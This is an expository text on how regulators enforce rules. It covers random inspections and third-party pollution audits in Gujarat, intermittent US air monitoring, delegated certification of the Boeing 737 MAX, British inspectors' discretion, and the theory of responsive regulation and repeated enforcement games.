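Only the first of these changes is distinguishable from chance, and only by a lenient statistical test. Average pollution did not fall detectably. The extra inspections seem to have led a few plants slightly above the limit to get slightly below it, while the worst polluters continued as before. A letter reminding plants of their limits had no detectable effect either, so plants were probably not breaking the rules out of ignorance.

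#### Why the extra inspections achieved little

Inspections change a plant's behaviour through their consequences, and in Gujarat there were usually few. The board kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, and the random inspections found fewer such plants than the officials' own inspections. Even a reading more than five times the limit lowered the chance that the board would drop the matter at a given step only from about 86% to about 70%.

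The experiment changed both the number of inspections and who chose the targets, so the economists could not measure the value of the officials' choices by comparing the two groups. They used a model to estimate it instead.

The economists first worked out what it cost a plant to be caught. The board documents all its actions, so they could link inspection reports, warnings, closure orders and invoices for new equipment into chains. One plant was inspected in September 2008 and ordered to close in January 2009. It installed equipment within about two weeks, but the board inspected it twice more and ordered it closed again in May. The plant then changed its production process, and the board let it reopen in June. The economists used thousands of such steps to estimate the cost a plant could expect after an inspection found a given level of pollution.

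Then they modelled the manager's choice. A plant that already owns pollution controls still has to pay to run them. In the model it does so if

cost of running the controls < number of inspections × (expected penalty with the controls off − expected penalty with them on).

Suppose a filter costs $2,500 a year to run, and each inspection costs a plant $1,000 more on average if the filter is off. A manager who expects one or two inspections a year will leave the filter off, but one who expects three will run it. If an agency can make three inspections a year and oversees three such plants, none will run its filter if the agency visits each plant once, but one will if it receives all three visits. Choosing the dirtiest plant for those visits removes the most pollution.

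Duflo and colleagues found that officials in Gujarat inspected half of the plants less than once a year, but might inspect those they expected to be dirtiest ten times. In their model, the inspections that officials assigned caused three times as much abatement as the same number assigned at random.

That factor of three comes from a simulation that assumes managers weigh costs in roughly this way. But there is separate evidence that the officials knew something useful. Among plants outside the treatment group, those that the researchers had secretly measured at more than five times the limit received about 0.67 more inspections in the following year than compliant plants with similar characteristics, against an average of 1.4. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for the board's own recent readings, so the officials must have had other information, perhaps from listening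 to neighbours or remembering which managers had lied to them.

The model's estimates imply, though, that officials could see less than 2% of the variation in pollution that plants' recorded characteristics cannot explain. In the economists' simulations, a regulator with poor information does best by concentrating its visits on the few plants it most suspects, and one with better information should spread them more widely. So poor information can explain why the board neglected half of the plants, even without favouritism.

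This is a good defence of discretion when the aim is to remove as much pollution as possible, but a weaker one when a legislature has forbidden something absolutely. A violator whom officials do not suspect faces almost no risk of being caught, so the ban becomes close to voluntary for that firm. An agency could reserve, say, a tenth of its inspections for randomly chosen sites and still keep most of the benefit of targeting. Those visits would catch fewer serious violators, but they would show the agency what its targeting was missing.

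### Auditors whom the polluter pays

If inspectors know too little, an agency can require firms to supply the information. The High Court of Gujarat tried this in 1996, after inspections had failed to enforce pollution limits. It required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Auditors were to visit in three seasons, measure pollution each time and send a report to the plant and the state pollution control board.

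Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, under rules that looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose certification. Even so, auditors and plants told researchers that a report could be bought for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. That was less than it cost to take the readings and have a laboratory analyse them, so some auditors were evidently making the numbers up.

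Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, checked auditors' pollution readings by sending independent engineers to repeat them at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Under the ordinary audit system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as below the limit. Many of the false readings were only just below it, presumably because much lower ones would have been more likely to attract attention.

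The same study tested a different arrangement on half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Independent engineers rechecked a random 20% of readings. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the engineers would check.
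- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the rechecks.

False reports of compliance fell by 80%. Some auditors worked for plants in both groups at the same time, and they reported more honestly about the plants in the new scheme. The same people were responding to a different employer and a real chance of being caught, so replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones cannot explain the improvement.

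Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest plants. The later supplement on inspections shows a similar pattern. The new audit scheme did not clearly raise the share of readings that met the limit, but it cut the share at ten times the limit or more by about 1.7 percentage points, from about 2.5% in the comparison group. This estimate is also only weakly distinguishable from chance. If it is right, better audits reduced the worst harm without making many more plants compliant, which is good for the river but does little to get an absolute ban obeyed.

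It is slightly puzzling that plants cleaned up at all, because the board had treated its review of audits as a formality. Industry had even sued to abolish the scheme on the ground that the board did not follow up on the reports. The economists think plants expected the board to take reliable reports more seriously. They could not tell which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new scheme got all four, but they found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own.

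A legislature that wants to copy the scheme should probably copy all of it. Gujarat adopted much of it in January 2015, when the board issued guidelines that provided for random assignment, fixed fees or central payment, and random checks, according to the International Growth Centre's *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution*. Laws that require audits of AI developers raise the same question of who chooses and pays the auditor.

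### Air monitors that run one day in six

Accurate instruments can also give misleading results if the people being monitored know when the instruments are running. Under the US Clean Air Act, the EPA uses thousands of monitors, which it operates with state and local agencies, to decide whether an area meets the national air quality limits. Some run every day, but others run once every three, six or 12 days on a predictable schedule. A monitor that runs every sixth day misses about 300 days a year.

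*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to compare air quality on monitored and unmonitored days around monitors that run every sixth day. Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so without strategic behaviour the air should be equally clean on both. It was significantly worse when the monitors were off. Zou attributes this to people temporarily reducing pollution on monitored days, especially when pollution was high and a city risked breaking the national limit.

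Local governments may have helped to arrange this. Cities issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which Zou reads as a sign that local governments were coordinating the reductions. The warnings may persuade residents to drive less. They can also help people with asthma, but those people need them just as much on the other five days. Industry seems to have been involved as well. The American Economic Association, which published the study, notes that the counties with the largest gaps tended to have a lot of wood product manufacturing and mining. This correlation across counties does not identify any particular mill that timed its emissions.

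Local agencies can also affect the data by switching a monitor off. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) develops a method that uses the timing of shutdowns to detect whether local governments skip monitoring when they expect the air to get worse. Monitors break down, so one missing day proves nothing, but repeated shutdowns on days when the local government expects bad air are harder to excuse.

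None of this required a federal official to choose leniency. Whoever set the six-day schedule may have been thinking only about the cost of running monitors. But an official who learns that firms are exploiting the schedule and keeps it anyway has made a choice about enforcement. The EPA Office of Inspector General (2025) has examined intermittent monitoring and the "pollution gap". The cheapest remedy would be to keep the same number of monitoring days but choose them at random and not announce them. Local staff who operate the monitors would still have to know the dates, which is a weakness if their own government wants favorable readings.

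### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Regulators sometimes rely on a firm's own employees because nobody else understands the product as well. US airlines may not carry passengers in an aircraft type that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has not certified. The value of this strict rule depends on how the FAA checks designs against its standards. Under Organization Designation Authorization, a programme Congress mandated, the FAA delegates some of this work to manufacturers. Boeing, for example, pays the salaries of employees whom the FAA has authorised to carry out certification tasks on the agency's behalf.

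Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed less than five months apart, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down when it should not have. Regulators grounded the type worldwide for 20 months. After an 18-month investigation, the House Transportation Committee blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions and secrecy, along with "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", in a report quoted by AVweb.

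One of the committee's findings shows how relying on the firm can go wrong. Federal guidelines assumed that a pilot would react to an unexpected MCAS activation within four seconds. In Boeing's own simulator, a test pilot took more than ten and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. The committee also described conflicts of interest among the Boeing employees who did work for the FAA.

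Good Morning America quotes the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, as saying the problem was that the aircraft "was compliant and not safe." If he was right, the main fault lay in the standards, and stricter checking would have confirmed that the aircraft met them. But the finding of compliance relied partly on work by Boeing's employees, and the FAA had not seen a test result that contradicted one of its assumptions, so nobody can say with confidence what a fully informed FAA would have concluded.

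The FAA may also have given a familiar design too little scrutiny. The MAX was a new version of an aircraft that the agency first approved in the 1960s, and the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* reports that inquiries after the crashes raised concerns about how the agency reviewed changes to existing designs. Merrill suspected that FDA officials likewise gave familiar food additives too little scrutiny.

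Delegation also has serious defenders. A panel of outside experts reviewed the certification process and concluded that it was effective and had contributed to the world's safest aviation system. FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX* reports that the panel opposed any attempt to "systematically dismantle" the use of delegated authority. The panel used a different kind of evidence from the committee's. Its executive summary, published by the US Department of Transportation (2020), describes six months of meetings with FAA managers, safety specialists, trade associations and unions. Such people are well placed to judge how a system normally works, but less likely to discover what one manufacturer has concealed.

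The panel could be right about aviation in general and the committee right about the MAX. Delegation works well while a manufacturer is candid, but a regulator has little reason to test that candour when the manufacturer's safety record is good. The FAA could adapt the remedy from Gujarat by repeating a random sample of Boeing's safety tests with its own pilots, since it could not redo all of the company's engineering. It could also demand all the raw results, including those from tests that Boeing had not planned to submit. Someone outside the company could easily reproduce a ten-second delay in a simulator once they knew to look for it.

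### When targeting becomes avoidance

An official who steers inspectors away from a powerful firm can always say that experience guides how the agency uses its limited resources. Some patterns in the records help test that explanation.

One possible sign of capture is that inspectors rarely visit large firms. This proves little by itself, because a large plant may have better equipment and a full-time environmental staff, so a regulator might reasonably spend its time elsewhere. But large plants can also do more damage. A test for capture would check whether inspectors visit large firms less often than small firms that do equal harm. That requires a measure of pollution that the agency did not produce, such as the readings that the economists in Gujarat kept from the board.

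Another warning sign is a cluster of readings just below the limit. An honest plant can also produce one, since a manager who pays for every unit of abatement will stop soon after reaching the limit. If independent engineers repeat the measurements and find the same values, the plants are complying by a narrow margin, but if they find higher ones, somebody has been falsifying the readings. If a statute bans any amount of a substance, readings have no positive limit to cluster under, so an auditor would look for suspiciously many results of "not detected". The laboratory's method matters here because a firm that sends its samples to the laboratory with the least sensitive instrument can report a clean result every time without lying.

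The absence of unannounced visits is perhaps the easiest sign to check, because an agency can count them. Inspectors sometimes need an appointment, for instance to question the engineer who runs a system or to watch a test, but they don't need one to sample an outfall pipe. An agency that always calls ahead sees only how plants perform when they expect an inspection. Comparing readings from announced and unannounced visits to the same plants would show how much the plants benefit from the warning, but an agency that makes no unannounced visits can't make that comparison.

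## Deciding whether to warn, negotiate or prosecute

When an inspector finds a violation of an absolute rule, the law gives her no reason to consider what a remedy would cost or, if liability is also strict, who was at fault. British inspectors have long considered both anyway, and have mostly responded to violations with advice and warnings. Researchers who read their files or accompanied them on visits, mainly between the 1960s and the 1990s, documented the reasons in detail.

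### A grindstone that nobody could lawfully use

The Factories Act 1937 required employers to fence every dangerous part of a machine securely. If a fixed guard would not work, a device that automatically kept the operator away from the part was enough, but the section made no exception for cost. Judges had already read similar words in an older Act strictly. In a 1919 case, an employer had taken the guards off a circular saw, with his workmen's consent, because the logs were too big to cut with the guards on. A jury found that fencing the saw was not commercially practicable, but the appeal court held that this was no defence, according to Lord Shepherd's speech in Hansard's *The Factories Act 1961 Section 14(2)*.

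In November 1951 a fitter named Frost was grinding a small piece of metal at a steelworks near Chester. The metal jerked forward and pulled his thumb against the stone, which was turning at about 1,450 revolutions a minute. A hood covered the top and back of the stone but left six or seven inches exposed at the front to allow grinding. Frost sued his employer, but the trial judge dismissed the claim, saying that a fully enclosed stone would be safer but "no use as a machine".

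In *John Summers & Sons Ltd v Frost* (1954), the Court of Appeal found for Frost by two votes to one. Lord Justice Somervell, dissenting, pointed out that a breach of the section was also a crime. He thought Parliament "cannot have intended to prohibit the use of rotating grindstones".

The House of Lords nonetheless upheld Frost's claim in 1955. It treated the duty to fence as absolute, as LawTeacher's *John Summers & Sons Ltd v Frost* explains, and did not reduce his damages for any carelessness on his part. The headnote to the House of Lords' *John Summers & Sons Ld. Appellants; and Frost Respondent* (1955) summarises the problem as "Compliance with Act rendering machine unusable".

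The Lords left some room for judgement about which parts of a machine were "dangerous". A part counted only if someone could reasonably foresee an injury from it, although employers had to allow for workmen's lapses, according to the case summary *John Summers and Sons Ltd v Frost*. Once a part counted as dangerous, the employer had to fence it even if the fence would make the machine useless.

The Lords were more lenient about what a fence was for, so the duty, though absolute, covered fewer and fewer accidents. In 1946 they rejected a claim by a woman hit in the eye by a flying splinter, reasoning that a fence was meant to keep the worker out, not to keep the machine's products in. In 1962 they rejected another claim because the worker's tool, not his hand, had touched the unfenced part.

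An inspector who applied the Frost ruling literally would have had to act against every workshop with an ordinary grindstone. If the inspector ignored the ruling, the grindstones were still illegal, and a worker who lost a thumb could still sue. Where injured people can bring their own claims, an inspector's leniency removes only part of the pressure on a firm to comply.

### What factory inspectors did

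The sociologist W. G. Carson studied the Factory Inspectorate's files for a 1970 article and found that violations were frequent and that inspectors rarely prosecuted them. He later called this the "conventionalisation" of factory crime. Parliament had made these violations crimes, but the public did not think of them as real crime, and inspectors tolerated many of them.

Nationally, inspectors prosecuted 1,812 people or firms under the Factories Act in 1973, according to Hansard (1974). Lord Shepherd put the number of factory accidents in 1960 at 190,000. If accidents were about as common in 1973, there was roughly one prosecution for every hundred accidents. The comparison is crude, because many accidents involve no violation and most violations injure nobody.

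The Chief Inspector of Factories defended the inspectors' approach in his report for 1969. He wrote that stationing an inspector in every factory was as unthinkable as making every fifth car a police car. He thought most employers would comply better if inspectors persuaded them that compliance was good practice. A committee of inquiry under Lord Robens largely agreed in 1972. It thought few violations were clear-cut or reckless, and recommended prosecution only for "flagrant, wilful or reckless" offences that had caused or could have caused serious injury. (A lawyer, John Payne, later sent the committee's report to a parliamentary committee in Queensland, with a covering letter published as Payne (2018), *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public hearing*.)

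That recommendation would have put a test of fault into the enforcement of offences that Parliament had defined without one. The committee also wanted inspectors to have administrative sanctions, such as notices requiring an employer to improve a workplace. A study of several British agencies by Jeremy Rowan-Robinson and colleagues found that officials who have such sanctions prosecute less, so adding them may not make enforcement tougher.

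### Bargaining over water pollution

Keith Hawkins, who spent 30 months studying water pollution officers in Britain, gives the fullest account of how officials make these choices. A 1951 Act made it an offence to pollute a river, or to discharge into one without official consent, and the prosecutor did not have to prove fault. But Hawkins found in *Environment and enforcement* that officers prosecuted only as a last resort.

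Water authorities negotiated the terms of each consent under the 1951 Act separately and could consider what was feasible, so the Act was not an absolute prohibition in every respect. Hawkins's study is therefore better evidence of how officials take blame into account when enforcing a strict liability offence than of how they enforce an absolute ban.

In practice, an officer called something "pollution" when he thought he had to act on it. Hawkins concluded that pollution was "an organizational and moral rather than a legal construct" (quoted in *Compliance Without Coercion*, Reiss's 1985 review of Hawkins's book). Officers generally put up with a discharge if it stayed within tolerable limits, did not attract public attention and did not encourage the polluter to do it again.

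When officers did respond to a discharge, they considered how bad it was and whether the polluter could have avoided it. According to *Managing Discretion* (Black 2001), a review of enforcement research, they insisted on a prompt remedy if there was serious harm or an immediate risk of it, whoever was to blame. With a lesser spill, they asked whether it was an accident. Their answer depended heavily on whether the firm had polluted before, whether it had been honest about it, and how it had responded to earlier requests. Two firms could therefore spill the same amount of the same chemical and get different treatment.

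A firm's history is reasonable evidence of how it will behave, but officers also relied on stereotypes. They expected small urban firms run by "self made men" to be careless or uncooperative, and farmers to be stubborn. But Reiss reports that they also sympathised with family farms, which often could not easily afford the remedy.

Blame was especially hard to assign in large companies. A spill might happen because a holiday replacement did not know which valve to close, or because a supervisor forgot to pass on an instruction. Officers often treated such spills as inevitable. If a spill was too serious or visible to ignore, they needed someone to hold accountable and usually chose a junior employee or his immediate supervisor. The managers who had set the budgets for training and equipment were less likely to be blamed.

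#### Time, bluff and defiance

Officers treated compliance as something a firm approached gradually. An officer would accept a discharge that was still too dirty if the firm agreed to install a filter by a certain date, and would then ask for further improvements. In return the firm avoided prosecution and got time to find the money. The sixty-day letter to the plating works in the earlier example is this kind of bargain.

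Officers had a weak position in these bargains because going to court was slow and the penalties were small. They bluffed, exaggerating the chance of prosecution and the size of the fine. An officer who prosecuted risked showing everyone how small the fine was, so low fines can make prosecution rarer as well as less painful. Reiss thought this was dangerous because officials who must produce results without adequate legal powers are tempted to claim powers they don't have. He wanted legislators to give them adequate powers.

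Defiance finally led to prosecution. An officer who had asked repeatedly without result saw the refusal as an attack on the agency's authority, and Black reports that such prosecutions punished the attack more than the discharge. This is understandable, since an agency that relies on persuasion can't let firms ignore it. But it meant that a polite manager could keep polluting for months longer by holding meetings and offering plans, while a rude one went to court for the same discharge.

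Hawkins thought officers bargained with polluters for moral as well as practical reasons. In his account, the public did not clearly regard industrial pollution as wrong, especially when it was a by-product of useful work, and an agency that punished people for it would have lost the public's consent. This explanation, which describes Britain around 1980, would fit badly where the public strongly supports a ban, though even there people may be less keen to punish a particular local employer.

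### Stricter and milder inspectorates

Some inspectorates were more patient than others. Bridget Hutter, who studied several of them, distinguished a "persuasive" approach from an "insistent" one. Officers using either approach wanted compliance more than punishment. Persuasive officers explained the law, coaxed firms to comply, and gave them as long as they needed. Insistent officers also explained and negotiated, but they set firmer limits and used sanctions sooner if a firm did not meet them.

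Hutter's work suggests that a shortage of staff can make officials stricter as well as more lenient. An inspector with too many sites may issue a notice because that is faster than explaining to a manager what is wrong. Rowan-Robinson and his colleagues also doubted that a lack of money explained why agencies prosecuted so rarely. They argued that agencies spend money on what they value, so an agency that regarded prosecution as a success would find the staff for it.

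Familiarity may matter more. Peter Grabosky and John Braithwaite compared Australian agencies and found that an agency used formal sanctions less if it

- regulated few firms,
- regulated a single, uniform industry, or
- sent its inspectors to the same firms often.

One group of researchers expected agencies that recruited from the industry to prosecute less, but did not find this. Other researchers found that shared professional experience, or living in the same community, made officials more conciliatory. Some agencies move inspectors between districts to stop them from getting too close to firms, but this means losing what the inspectors have learned about each site.

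These findings do not prove capture, since an inspector who knows a plant well may also know that a violation there is harmless. Braithwaite, Grabosky and John Walker studied 101 Australian agencies and found that most did little persuading or punishing. The agencies inspected firms superficially and occasionally imposed small penalties. The researchers thought these agencies mattered too little for firms to bother capturing them.

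Most of the studies Black reviews suggest that officials punish small firms more readily than large ones, which matches the American penalty data Rechtschaffen reported. There are innocent explanations, for example that large firms have more resources to comply. But large firms are also better able to appeal, complain to senior officials and recognise a bluff.

### The argument against going by the book

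American officials had a reputation for being more legalistic than British ones, and the American scholars Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan made the best-known argument against literal enforcement. In *Going by the Book* (1982), they described reading rules narrowly and punishing violations readily as "regulatory unreasonableness."

Their reasoning starts from the fact that legislators write one rule for thousands of workplaces, so any rule will forbid some things that are harmless at a particular site. If an inspector enforces it there, the firm spends money and nobody is safer. Its managers conclude that the agency cares about paperwork, so they stop volunteering information, do the legal minimum and look for loopholes. The agency writes more detailed rules to close the loopholes, and these fit individual sites even worse. The grindstone example shows how this starts, since a manager told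 to enclose it would probably not have taken the inspector's next suggestion very seriously.

How persuasive this is depends on the kind of firm. Kagan and John Scholz described three kinds in 1984. "Amoral calculators" break the law when it pays. "Political citizens" usually obey but may resist a rule they think unreasonable. "Organisationally incompetent" firms mean to comply but manage it badly. Punishment suits calculators, but it antagonises political citizens and does not teach incompetent firms how to run a filter. Advice helps incompetent firms, but calculators exploit it.

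Inspectors rarely know which kind of firm they are dealing with, and one firm may be a mix of all three. Kagan and Scholz therefore wanted inspectors to adjust their approach as they learned more. The enforcement pyramid, a series of responses that escalates from persuasion to closure, develops this idea.

Bardach and Kagan's argument faces two difficulties when applied to an absolute prohibition. First, a legislature may have chosen a flat ban, accepting that it would be unreasonable at some sites, because it did not trust inspectors to identify those sites. The Gujarat officials' limited knowledge of individual plants suggests that such distrust can be sensible. Second, a resentful firm may still obey, so managers' dislike of strict enforcement does not show that it is counterproductive. It is counterproductive only if it leads to more harm than a milder approach would have.

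Advocates of deterrence add that sanctions can influence a company's internal decisions. A safety manager who asks for a new machine guard is competing with colleagues who want new equipment, and the prospect of prosecution strengthens her case. If inspectors always give the company more time, her colleagues can reasonably say that the guard can wait until next year.

### What officials weigh

The studies describe a fairly consistent set of considerations, and few of them appear in any statute.

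- Time to prepare a case. The Robens committee found that inspectors were reluctant to spend it because the resulting fines achieved so little, particularly against large firms.
- The risk of losing in court. Officers suspected magistrates of siding with businessmen and farmers, and some magistrates were businessmen or farmers themselves. Even a victory could do damage if the court's reading of the rule demanded less than firms had been agreeing to in negotiations.
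- Control of the case. Once an officer refers it upwards, superiors and lawyers decide what happens, and he may have to live with a settlement that he thinks is wrong.
- Future access to the firm. An inspector will be back next year, and needs people to tell her what has changed. This matters most at large, complicated plants that she can't understand without their help.
- The cost of compliance and the jobs that depend on the firm. *Policing Pollution* (1982), a study of officers who controlled discharges into sewers, examined how they viewed the costs to traders of complying and the costs to society if they did not. Officers' information about a firm's finances could be poor. Hutter found that some judged them by the size of the cars in the car park.
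- Complaints to superiors. A large company can go over an inspector's head, and Hawkins found that senior officials could be easier to persuade than hardened field officers.
- Blame after an accident. Inspectors who have dealt with a bad accident tend to be less flexible about whatever caused it. Agencies also punish more when politicians or journalists are watching, though Black notes that this may last only as long as the attention does.
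- Performance targets. If managers count notices and samples, inspectors will produce notices and samples, whether or not these make anyone safer.

The first six usually push an inspector towards leniency, and she feels most of them at once. The risk of blame pushes her towards strictness, but she will be blamed only if something goes wrong and someone connects it to her decision. Cancer takes years to appear, and usually nobody can say which factory caused it, so she has less personal reason to be strict about a trace of a carcinogen than about an unguarded saw. If a legislature bans a substance because its harm is slow and hard to trace, inspectors will have weak incentives to enforce the ban, because the harm is unlikely to be traced to their decisions.

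Time alone can be a good reason not to prosecute. Suppose a prosecution takes an inspector 20 working days and a warning letter takes half a day, so she can write 40 letters in the time one prosecution takes. If half the letters work, 20 plants stop violating the rule. The prosecution does as well only if it stops the violation at the plant she prosecutes and frightens 19 others into complying. That might happen in a small industry where everyone reads the trade press. But the letters may work only because managers believe a prosecution could follow. If so, and she never prosecutes, fewer of her letters will work each year.

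### Whether persuasion excuses corporate crime

Pearce and Tombs (1990), in *Ideology, Hegemony, and Empiricism*, attacked the theory behind this style of enforcement. Its supporters said that corporate violations differed from other crimes and needed different treatment, and that companies were mostly political citizens who made mistakes, so inspectors should act as consultants instead of policemen. Pearce and Tombs thought neither logic nor evidence supported this. In their view, a company that saves money by leaving a machine unfenced has made a choice, and an inspector who treats the result as a technical fault excuses a crime. They wanted tougher enforcement and a better law on when a corporation is criminally responsible.

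Hawkins (1990) replied to his critics in the same journal with *Compliance Strategy, Prosecution Policy, and Aunt Sally*. An Aunt Sally is a fairground dummy that people throw things at, so the title implied that the critics had attacked a position nobody held. Hawkins argued that officials had to be selective about punishment because there were huge numbers of violations, most people would regard many of them as minor, and agencies had few resources. He also argued that no single strategy made every company comply. Hawkins (1991) continued the argument in *Enforcing regulation. More of the Same from Pearce and Tombs*.

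Hawkins was surely right that no agency could prosecute everything, but that does not settle how much an agency should prosecute, or which firms. Pearce and Tombs could accept that inspectors must be selective and still argue that inspectors chose too few cases to prosecute, and the wrong ones.

Much of the evidence that companies mean well also came from the officers whose enforcement practices were in question. Genevra Richardson and colleagues, who studied British pollution officers, noticed a "striking coincidence" between the officers' preference for cooperation and their explanations of why firms broke the law. Officers who liked giving advice tended to attribute violations to problems that advice could fix. They may have been right about the firms, but a researcher who relies on inspectors' accounts can't easily check.

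The false audits in Gujarat and the cleaner air near some American monitors on the days they took readings look more like calculation than ignorance, which gives Pearce and Tombs some support. But plants in Gujarat had little to fear from the regulator, so their behaviour shows what firms do when enforcement is weak, not that prosecution would have worked better than persuasion backed by a credible threat.

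An agency could test how prosecution affects compliance and self-reporting by taking firms with similar first violations and choosing by lot which to advise, which to serve with a formal notice and which to prosecute. Independent engineers would then measure discharges or hazards at those firms and their competitors, without giving the agency the results, and researchers would count how often each firm reported its own problems. The results would support Pearce and Tombs's practical argument if the prosecuted firms and their competitors became cleaner and reported as much as before, and Bardach and Kagan's if they reported less and discharges rose. Courts might object to prosecuting by lottery, but researchers could get a similar comparison if the agency already assigned cases more or less at random to inspectors who differed in strictness.

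Scholars also dispute whether leniency went against Parliament's wishes. A review essay, *Regulation Standard Setting and Enforcement*, agrees that British regulators made little use of the criminal law, but questions the assumption that Parliament had wanted them to use it more. Parliament may have expected mild enforcement all along. Historians could look for signs of this in the debates on a bill and in the number of inspectors the government paid for afterwards.

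Experiments can't settle whether companies deserve punishment. Someone could accept that persuasion prevents more injuries and still think that an employer who knowingly left a machine unfenced deserves more than a warning letter. The Robens committee wanted to reserve prosecution for cases in which the public would generally expect and support it. But public opinion may itself depend on what inspectors do, since people have little reason to think of factory offences as crimes if inspectors almost never prosecute them.

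## Deciding when to escalate: responsive regulation and its tests

British pollution officers usually began with advice and prosecuted when a manager defied them, so a polite manager could go on polluting for months. Responsive regulation also begins with advice, but the next step depends on what the firm does about the violation. The theory's best-known form comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. Braithwaite had watched inspectors at work in nursing homes and coal mines and interviewed executives about why their companies obeyed the law.

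### How the pyramid works

The agency starts with persuasion, the base of an enforcement pyramid whose higher levels are increasingly severe sanctions. In Ayres and Braithwaite's example, if persuasion fails, the agency sends a warning letter. If the firm still does not comply, the agency imposes a civil fine, then prosecutes, then temporarily closes the plant or suspends the firm's licence, and finally revokes the licence. The width of each level represents its share of the agency's enforcement activity, so most of that activity should be persuasion.

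The agency escalates when a firm keeps refusing to put things right. Before each step, it should tell the firm what the next sanction will be and allow enough time to comply. When the firm starts to cooperate, the agency forgives it and goes back to persuasion, which gives a firm being punished a reason to reform.

Ayres and Braithwaite think regulators should try persuasion first because it is cheaper than going to court and because, like Bardach and Kagan, they think punishment antagonises firms that would have cooperated. Braithwaite saw nursing homes agree to expensive improvements where the agency never prosecuted anyone. At coal mines, safety directors would take a friendly inspector aside and point out a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix.

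But persuasion alone invites exploitation. Chester Bowles, who worked on American price controls during the Second World War, thought that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would probably obey, but only if the agency credibly threatened the 5%. These figures were one administrator's impressions, but they show the appeal of the pyramid. An inspector does not need to know in advance which kind of firm she is visiting, because she offers cooperation to every firm and learns which kind it is from its response.

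#### A credible top

The offer works only if managers believe that the agency will escalate. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the more severe the sanction at the top, the less often the agency will need anything above the base. But officials must also be able to use their sanctions. If an agency's only power is to take a television station off the air, it will hardly ever do so, and the station's owners know this. An agency therefore needs enough intermediate levels to have a response the public will accept for each kind of violation. Dwyer and Mendeloff similarly argued that some statutes are so strict that officials avoid applying them.

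There is little evidence about the top of the pyramid. Braithwaite's research on Australian agencies also identified a group that had enormous powers, such as taking over a bank or stopping production on an oil rig, but almost never used them and rarely prosecuted. Ayres and Braithwaite call these agencies "benign big guns", but concede that the data could not show how well the agencies achieved their goals. An agency might impose almost no sanctions because everyone fears it or because it is afraid to act.

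Later work also limits the claim that a more severe threat improves compliance. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* cites research by Erica Chenoweth and colleagues in which nonviolent resistance to governments succeeded twice as often as armed struggle. It concludes that the "benign big gun" idea fails as a general theory of how to influence people. Few regulators use violence, so this research does not refute the idea for fines and licences, but a severe threat can evidently provoke resistance as well as compliance.

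Ayres and Braithwaite propose another pyramid, this one for whole industries. The government begins by letting an industry regulate itself. If firms abuse this, the government can require each firm to write its own rules, which the government approves and enforces. The next level is ordinary regulation with discretionary punishment, and the top level is regulation with automatic punishment. They compare automatic punishment to an army burning the bridges behind it, which convinces the enemy that the army will fight because it can no longer retreat. A legislature that enacts an absolute prohibition with mandatory penalties goes straight to the top of this pyramid. This shows commitment, but it gives up the chance to reward an industry for behaving well.

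#### Public-interest groups

Repeated contact between inspectors and firms fosters both cooperation and capture. To counter capture, Ayres and Braithwaite propose bringing in a third party, such as an environmental group or a trade union. The group can see the agency's information, take part in negotiations with the firm, and sue or prosecute if the agency will not.

In the plating-works example, an anglers' association would see the test results and attend the meeting at which the agency offered sixty days to fix the filter. If the works was still discharging after that and the agency did nothing, the anglers could go to court. Their involvement makes a corrupt bargain harder, because the works would have to win over the anglers as well as the regional director. But the anglers could also block a sensible bargain, and someone has to pay for their chemist. They also may not represent the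 plant's workers or the people who drink the water.

### The repeated game

Political scientist John Scholz had already asked why a firm that cares only about money would cooperate with a lenient agency. Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, treated enforcement as a game that the firm and the agency play again and again. In each round the firm complies or evades, and the agency is lenient or strict. The firm has four possible payoffs, shown here with illustrative numbers:

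| | Agency is lenient | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | Reward, R = 3 | "Sucker" payoff, S = 0 |
| Firm evades | Temptation, T = 5 | Punishment, P = 1 |

In a single round, the firm does better by evading, whether the agency is lenient (5 rather than 3) or strict (1 rather than 0). In Scholz's model, the agency is similarly tempted to be strict with a firm that has complied. Both therefore end up with the punishment payoff, although both would prefer the reward payoff.

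Scholz based his own illustration on two air pollution cases in California. In one, the local agency let a manufacturer switch to a thicker oil instead of installing the scrubber the rule required. He estimated that this cut pollution by 100 tons a year for about $2 million. In another district, a firm that fought a similar rule probably paid more than $3 million a year and cut pollution by at most 75 tons. Even in the first case, the firm and the agency did not fully trust each other. The firm reported its progress in formal letters, which the agency would discuss only by telephone.

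Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose the agency is lenient until the firm evades once, and strict ever after. Let w be the weight that the firm gives to the next round compared with the present one. A firm that always complies gets

R + wR + w²R + … = R/(1 − w).

A firm that evades gets the temptation payoff once and the punishment payoff in every later round:

T + wP + w²P + … = T + wP/(1 − w).

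Complying is at least as good if R/(1 − w) ≥ T + wP/(1 − w). Multiplying both sides by (1 − w) and rearranging gives

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

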